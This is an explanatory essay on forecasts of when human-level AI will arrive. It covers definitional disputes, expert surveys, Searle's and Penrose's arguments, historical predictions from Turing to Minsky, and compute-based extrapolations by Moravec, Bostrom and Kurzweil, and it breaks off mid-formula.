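# When human-level AI will arrive: the predictions and their uncertainty

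## What "human-level AI" means and how a date for it is stated

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do across fields. One system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment, and could learn new kinds of work as they arose. Researchers have been predicting its arrival since 1950. Some derive a year from the growth of computing power. Others think it could plausibly arrive within a few decades but doubt that extrapolating a trend can determine the year. Current predictions differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters use the same words for different events.

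"Strong AI" is the older name for such a machine, which is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the newer term in 1997 when he wrote about automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wide use from about 2002. Philosophers often use "strong AI" in a different sense. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gave the name to the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Forecasters who put a date on strong AI are predicting how well a machine will perform, whether or not it understands anything.

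AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it compares with people.

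In 2016, Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, tried to define human-level AI precisely enough to forecast it. Under his definition, a machine must match the median-skilled paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. These numbers can be adjusted. Someone interested in the job market might prefer a target of 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might care more about a handful of occupations, such as AI research and computer security, than about all the rest. He also expected that by the time a machine reached human level in the last of the listed occupations, it would already be far beyond that level in most of the others.

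The wording can move a date by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and asked about two milestones:

- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- *Full automation of labour*: for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

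In both cases respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

The same survey could be used to report that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 or by 2116, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply ought to be close to doing every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Respondents who got the question on labour had first considered particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may have pictured more physical work, or answered according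 to what employers would adopt rather than what machines could do, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft their text and then checked it, make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

### Capability, use and social change

Even with the definition settled, a date can refer to different events. A system with the required capability may exist only inside the company that built it. Wide use in products and in the daily work of firms may come later, and measurable effects on productivity, employment or national security later still. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right.

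It is uncertain how long the gaps would last. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than electric motors, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A very capable system might also help deploy itself. But its developer could keep it inside the laboratory for some time for legal or strategic reasons. Most published dates are for capability, and even that may have no clear date, because controlled tests may not show how a system performs across the whole range of real work.

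### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years instead of naming one, and people in the field call the result a *timeline*. The 2023 forecast for HLMI gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for full automation of labour gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Two headlines could therefore give different years for HLMI and be quoting the same forecast.

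The *median date* is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the most likely year. If a forecaster gives each year from 2030 to 2039 a 4% chance and each year from 2040 to 2099 a 1% chance, the most likely years are all in the 2030s, but they add up to only 40%, so the median date is 2049. Timelines often have this shape, because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late. A median date can also be calculated when a forecaster gives some probability to "never", whereas an average date cannot.

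A single outcome can hardly refute such a forecast. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 also gives a 50% chance that it will arrive later or never. The range of dates therefore matters as much as the midpoint. In 2016, Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years away, or 2026 to 2136, and he called even that unstable.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such condition to the question on labour. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that condition, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or collapse that would prevent it. The respondent's overall probability of HLMI by 2047 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median date is later than 2047.

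Forecasts based on computing power use a few terms. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so Muehlhauser's ceiling of 10,000 times a worker's cost is four orders of magnitude above it. *Doubling time* is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years (2⁵ = 32) and gains an order of magnitude about every 6.6 years. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and a new method needs only a third of the computation for the same result, effective compute grows 30-fold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

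### Whether such a machine is possible

Anyone who gives one of these dates assumes that human-level AI is possible. The usual argument is that people do intellectual work with their brains, which are physical systems that obey the same laws as everything else. At least one arrangement of matter therefore has human-level abilities, and unless those abilities depend on living tissue, something people build could have them too.

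The argument so far applies to machines in general. Extending it to digital computers requires the further premise that the physics of the brain is computable, meaning that a computer following step-by-step rules could work out, closely enough, what a brain will do next. A large enough computer could then simulate a person's brain, take in what the person would take in and give the same answers. AI doesn't have to be built this way; the simulation only shows that a route exists, and that route may be extremely expensive. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, so a simulation that needed a power station's entire output to do a clerk's job would not qualify, even though it would satisfy the argument.

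Searle accepted much of this. He said a man-made machine could think, provided it had the causal powers of a brain, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a book of rules in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and sends other characters back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of them. He argued that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

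The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* arranges the many replies to this by how much they concede. According to the systems reply, the man is only a component, like a processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Defenders of the "virtual mind" reply think the running program may create a second mind that does the understanding, and that the man cannot access this mind even when he runs the program in his head. Others agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but hold that a computer with cameras and arms, able to see and handle a hamburger, could attach meanings to its symbols.

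A forecaster can leave this dispute open, because Searle's conclusion is compatible with a machine that does every job in the economy without understanding any of them. His argument assumes that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, though this assumption is not evidence that anyone can write such a program.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raised an objection that does bear on performance. Searle had allowed that a computer could simulate a brain, but Penrose argued that no computer could properly simulate even the outward behaviour of a conscious person. Penrose (1990), summarising his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, agreed that minds depend on the physics of brains but rejected the premise that this physics is computable. Mathematicians know of exactly defined processes that no algorithm can carry out, and Penrose proposed that conscious thought relies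 on a physical process of that kind. He thought this process probably lay in the poorly understood region between quantum physics and the physics of everyday objects, though he admitted that most physicists apparently saw no need for a new theory there.

Penrose's main evidence is a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. For any consistent system of formal rules F that is rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement G(F) that F cannot prove. A program that produces proofs is such a system. Suppose that some program F contained every method of proof open to human mathematicians. They trust their methods, so they would accept that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and would conclude that G(F) is true. They would then have established something that F cannot prove, even though F was supposed to contain all their methods. Penrose inferred that no such program exists.

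The problem is the step where the mathematicians accept that F is sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agreed that no system we could know to be sound captures human reasoning, but he did not see this as a threat to AI. Human reasoning might follow a sound program whose soundness people cannot establish, for example because the program is too long for anyone to survey.

In his later book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a second argument meant to close this gap. Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentators on the book, remarked that only Chalmers had discussed this argument in detail, and defended it against him. The argument starts by supposing "I am F". If I am F, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. G(F′) is then true, and F′ cannot prove it. Yet I have worked out that G(F′) is true by supposing that I am F, which is the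 kind of reasoning F′ was meant to contain, so I am not F. Chalmers objected that a reasoner convinced of its own soundness runs into contradiction whether or not it is a computer. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner judges only statements of the form "this computation never halts".

Gödel himself concluded that either the mind cannot be mechanised or some mathematical statements are absolutely undecidable. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) constructs a formal system with the notions of truth and provability that Penrose's second argument requires, and shows that Gödel's conclusion is provable in it. Penrose, however, needs to prove specifically that the mind cannot be mechanised. His argument also concerns an idealised mathematician who makes no errors, whereas human-level AI would only have to match real mathematicians.

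If Penrose were right, a digital computer could not reach human-level performance in any work that depends on conscious insight, and any date derived from the growth of computing power would be for something that cannot happen. HLMI covers every task, so a single task of this kind would make it impossible, though a lower bar like "most economically valuable work" might still be met. Penrose allowed that a device using non-computable physics might succeed, but thought that nobody yet knew enough to build one, even in principle. In 1990 he also guessed that no computer would properly pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future. In that test, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Penrose had asked for extensive probing, so five-minute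 conversations don't settle the matter, but the result makes his guess look less safe.

The case that human-level AI is possible is stronger than the case that it isn't, though it is not a proof. It also doesn't help predict a date, because a physical system could have human-level abilities in 1950 just as it can now, and this would be true whether the first such machine came in 2030 or 2130. The date depends on how much researchers still have to discover and how fast they will discover it.

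## Predictions from 1950 to the 1980s and how they turned out

In 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced what is now called the Turing test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would converse so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of telling it from a human after five minutes of questions.

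Turing expected the program to be harder to produce than the machine. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the test needed more than 10⁹ digits. Electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years could write roughly 10⁹ digits if they discarded nothing. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested building a simple machine that could learn as a child does and then teaching it. His calculation shows that the work could fit into fifty years, but not that it would take that long or that anyone would know what to write. Turing admitted that he had no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

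In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would pass for the human in at least 30% of five-minute conversations. Nobody had written a program that managed this in open conversation by 2000, although an ordinary desktop computer of that year had more storage than he thought the program would need. GPT-4.5 reached 73% in 2025, so Turing was at most about 25 years early. His target was also far below human-level AI. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field, but he gave no date for that.

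### Simon and Newell, Good and Minsky

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk to American operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and supply. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and the two had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk, with four predictions for the next ten years:

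- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Simon and Newell reasoned that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed and were improving fast. They expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In a study of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) interprets "in a visible future" as the next few decades, though Simon and Newell gave no year.

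The chess prediction came true about thirty years late. The best programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AGI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but mathematicians had posed the problem themselves, and some might not call it important. Nobody can say when the music prediction came true, because it doesn't specify how many critics must approve. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. The prediction about psychology still hasn't come true.

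Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He first published it in 1960, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. He again based it on the progress of problem-solving programs. Read alone, the prediction implies human-level AI by 1980 or 1985, which makes it more than forty years overdue. Muehlhauser doubts this reading because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

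This softens the prediction only a little. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, if the machines are more useful elsewhere. A machine that did every job a little worse or at greater cost than a person would fulfil Simon's prediction but fall short of HLMI. Even this weaker standard has not been met as of 2026, most obviously for physical work in unfamiliar surroundings.

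The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected machines to go well beyond human level. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

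In 1962 Good argued from evolution. It took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form, so he thought the main problem was matching the intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton only slightly more. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. The argument ranks the steps by difficulty but doesn't imply a date. Good predicted 1978 and called that year a guess. He based his 1970 prediction on the number of neurons in the brain and on when cheap, fast components or a good understanding of language would be available, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015).

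Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by October 2026, so Good's guess of 1978 was at least 48 years too early and his guess of 1994 at least 32. His estimate of the wait also grew, from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to programs that could already play games, learn to play them, do abstract mathematics and deal with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when computers were reaching the top level in chess but could not hold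 an ordinary conversation. On a generous reading, language models might now have fulfilled his 1967 prediction about thirty years late, but if "solved" means human-level AI, it has still not come true.

A much bolder prediction appeared under Minsky's name in *Life* magazine in 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach is an unreliable source. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, gave Turing's first name as Ronald, and claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later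 recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so it isn't certain what Minsky believed in 1970, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as his prediction.

### What other researchers expected

Most early papers on AI gave no date for human-level AI. The best evidence of what the field as a whole thought is a 1972 poll, which *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported in *Nature*. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first group had been proved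 wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so the third and largest group was right.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued from this poll that the early overoptimism did not last. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), she takes the median answer to be fifty years, a longer wait than the median in almost every survey since. But respondents seem to have had only five options, and someone who thought 35 years most likely may have chosen fifty, so the true median could be anywhere from 20 to 50 years. Even the more hopeful respondents mostly seem to have chosen twenty years, since *Michie Survey*, also from AI Impacts, reports that hardly anyone chose less. Nobody knows how the pollsters selected the 67 respondents, and they don't seem to have asked how confident the respondents were. Michie himself wrote that an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress "is lacking at present" and that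 he could only record opinions.

Some researchers were also cautious. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years before then, but added that the number of years might be "10 or 500". In 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. The neural networks behind today's language models fit his description fairly well, and they took decades to develop.

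McCarthy became less certain about when human-level AI would arrive. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In his 1973 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was still sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a good chance of producing it "in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to designing an artificial animal from DNA with chosen, heritable properties. In 1977 he told a reporter that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

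### The first-step fallacy

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had explained why the optimists were likely to be wrong. Researchers had quickly written programs that proved simple theorems, solved puzzles and played board games, and they regarded these as first steps that would lead to human-level AI if they kept going. Dreyfus replied that the path might not be continuous. Someone who climbs a tree to reach the Moon can also report steady progress until the top of the tree. He thought that people solve problems by seeing at once which few possibilities matter, whereas the programs searched through possibilities by rule. He therefore did not take the success of search on small problems as a sign that it would succeed on large ones. Later writers called the optimists' mistake the *first-step fallacy*.

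Arithmetic supports him. A chess program that considers 30 moves in every position has to examine 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to look four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. To look eight moves ahead, it has to examine 30⁸, or about 656 billion. Researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*, and Michie described it as the natural enemy of anyone working on AI.

Knowledge of the subject can keep the combinatorial explosion under control. Michie's example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. One compound had more than 11 million possible structures. By applying chemical theory to measurements from a mass spectrometer, DENDRAL cut these to 22,366, and with data from a second instrument it cut them to one. But chemists had to supply the theory, and the theory didn't help with other kinds of problems. Michie also noted that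 the computer on the Apollo spacecraft could navigate to the Moon because a few equations described everything it would meet. A robot sent to the tobacconist would have a harder job because it might find the stairs blocked or the front door locked, and nobody could program a response to every such problem in advance.

The combinatorial explosion was also central to the applied mathematician James Lighthill's review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which published it with replies by Michie and others as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He thought work on general-purpose robots, which was meant to connect these two activities, had achieved little because methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones. The British government then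 stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI spending around this time, and some histories call the period that followed the first "AI winter".

Dreyfus's reputation has risen since. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) closely analyses five predictions, including his criticism of AI. Muehlhauser had expected to find the 1965 report weak, but judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for "a digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. On that reading, he gave a strong reason to reject dates like Simon's, but none to think human-level AI impossible.

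Excitement returned in the early 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. Hardly anyone took such successes as a reason to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and at a panel in 1984 senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against overselling their work. In 1985, however, Ray Solomonoff, who had helped found the field, estimated that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years, and that a machine with near-human ability to solve problems in some technical professions would take another ten to fifteen. That put the machine's arrival between 1996 and 2050.

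### "Always twenty years away"

Several of these predictions were for about twenty years ahead, and a common joke is that human-level AI will always be twenty years away. In *When will AI reach human-level intelligence?* (2012), Paul Werbos recalled the same joke about fusion power from his time at the US Department of Energy. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to test whether the joke was accurate. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

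Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, the 50% year when someone gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer when the source was a group. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that year unchanged. This made the predictions comparable but discarded most of what the forecasters had said about their uncertainty. It also gave a survey like Michie's, with 67 respondents, the same weight as one person's guess.

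Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They had expected this, because experts judge best when they get quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI don't. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

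The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date. In that column, "expert authority" meant that the date rested on expert judgement without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Five forecasters, including Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

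Armstrong then compared different groups of forecasters. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still thought that every group except "everyone else" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

That preference may partly reflect who was in the collection. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection belonged to the same circles as many of the forecasters. People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to publish a date than people who expect a long wait.

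About two thirds of the predictions labelled as expert fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years, so experts have not always put AI about twenty years away. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts in the collection from between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power, so there is no sign that researchers kept promising AI in twenty years throughout the 1970s and 1980s. He agrees that optimism ran high between 1956 and 1973 but thinks that later writers have exaggerated it, partly because they quote Simon's sentence out of context and rely on the quotation that Minsky denied. Many people at the time were unconvinced. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and, when Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do,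 asked how long he would have to wait.

The failure of these predictions cannot establish that anyone who now expects human-level AI within twenty years is repeating the old mistake. Until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can fail. Someone who said in 1970 that it would come in 2200 may be just as wrong as Minsky was, but nobody can know that yet. The same predictions would have failed whether human-level AI is one year away or a hundred.

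The reasoning behind the old predictions is more informative than the dates. Simon and Minsky had seen programs solve small problems and assumed that programs would soon solve large ones. Turing and Good tried to estimate the size of the task, but neither had evidence that favored one year over another. Forecasts based on the same reasoning today deserve the same doubt, however impressive the latest system is, while forecasts based on better evidence should be judged on that evidence. Forecasters who avoided error in the 1970s did so largely by committing themselves to very little. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, counted from 1977, runs from 1982 to 2477, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

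## Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the argument from computing power

Simon and Minsky judged progress by what programs could do, which nobody had a scale to measure. The price of computing was measurable and had been falling for decades. Anyone who could estimate how much computing a human brain does could extend that trend to find the year in which an equally powerful machine would become affordable. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who developed early systems for reading printed text and recognising speech, has used this reasoning since 1999 to predict that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Much of the argument was already in print by 1999.

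### The retina, the brain and the price of a computer

In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to handle even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought AI needed much faster machines and tried to work out how much faster.

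His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second.
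- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

He expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The retina figure compares two systems that do the same work. Scaling it up to the whole brain is riskier, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that everything else people do can be programmed as efficiently as edge detection.

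Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue had about one thirtieth of the estimated power and played about as well as Kasparov, so Moravec supposed that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so if the estimate had been a hundred times higher, he could have supposed one three-thousandth instead.

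Moravec's dates had moved much later by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale project could build such a machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) describes a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". His 1988 book *Mind Children* raised the estimate to 10¹³ and predicted a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030.

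The change in the brain estimate explains only part of this delay. In 1974 Moravec calculated that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the estimate from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds ten years, and cutting the machine's price from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds a little over thirty. Together, the two changes move the date from about 1984 to the mid-2020s. Any date derived from computing power therefore depends on an assumption about how much someone will spend on a single machine.

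His 1998 prediction did well as a forecast of hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

### Vinge and Bostrom

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological *singularity*, a point after which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of predicting it fail. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. His milestone was broader than human-level AI, because it also covered networks that "wake up", people closely linked to computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

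Vinge knew how uncertain the comparison with the brain was. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of it. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which would have put the computers of the day up to ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so that human-level AI would arrive only after computers had become much more powerful than brains. He didn't estimate how long these would last, so his argument for an upper limit of 2030 is weaker than his argument that the hardware would be ready.

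The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the uncertainty about the brain's computing power more systematically in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he estimated that simulating every neuron separately would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

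*Moore's law* is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip and, loosely, of computing power. Bostrom did not think it could support predictions more than about fifteen years ahead. For the software, he hoped neuroscientists would learn the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them. His "wild guess" was that this would take "something like fifteen years", which meant 2012.

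In October 2005 Bostrom added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. Hardware as powerful as Moravec thought necessary has now existed for more than twenty years, so reaching that level didn't produce human-level AI within a few years. Moravec could reply that nobody was going to use a scarce supercomputer to imitate one person, and that AI researchers needed the same power at a price they could afford.

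### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's main addition was a theory of why the hardware trend should continue. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) develops the argument of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepts that any particular technology eventually stops improving. Its progress follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. But as one technology approaches its limit, engineers develop another, and each generation of tools helps them design the next. Kurzweil claims that overall progress therefore continues exponentially, and that the exponential rate itself increases.

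Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century, built with five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He found that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the last of these technologies. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

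*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his next book, gives a mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, so W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds that the money spent on computing, N, also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and that more money means faster progress:

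dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which makes the growth of W *double exponential*.

Accelerating growth follows from the model's assumptions, but those assumptions could be wrong. One is that discoveries don't get harder to make as knowledge accumulates. If the rate of knowledge growth were instead proportional to the square root of computing power, then in the first version of the model knowledge (W) would grow only as the square of time, rather than exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also considers equations under which knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil rejects them because matter and energy are finite and because a double exponential fits the past data. His "law" is therefore a curve fitted to past prices, with an explanation of why the curve might continue.

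This part of the argument can be checked. Kurzweil's curve for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

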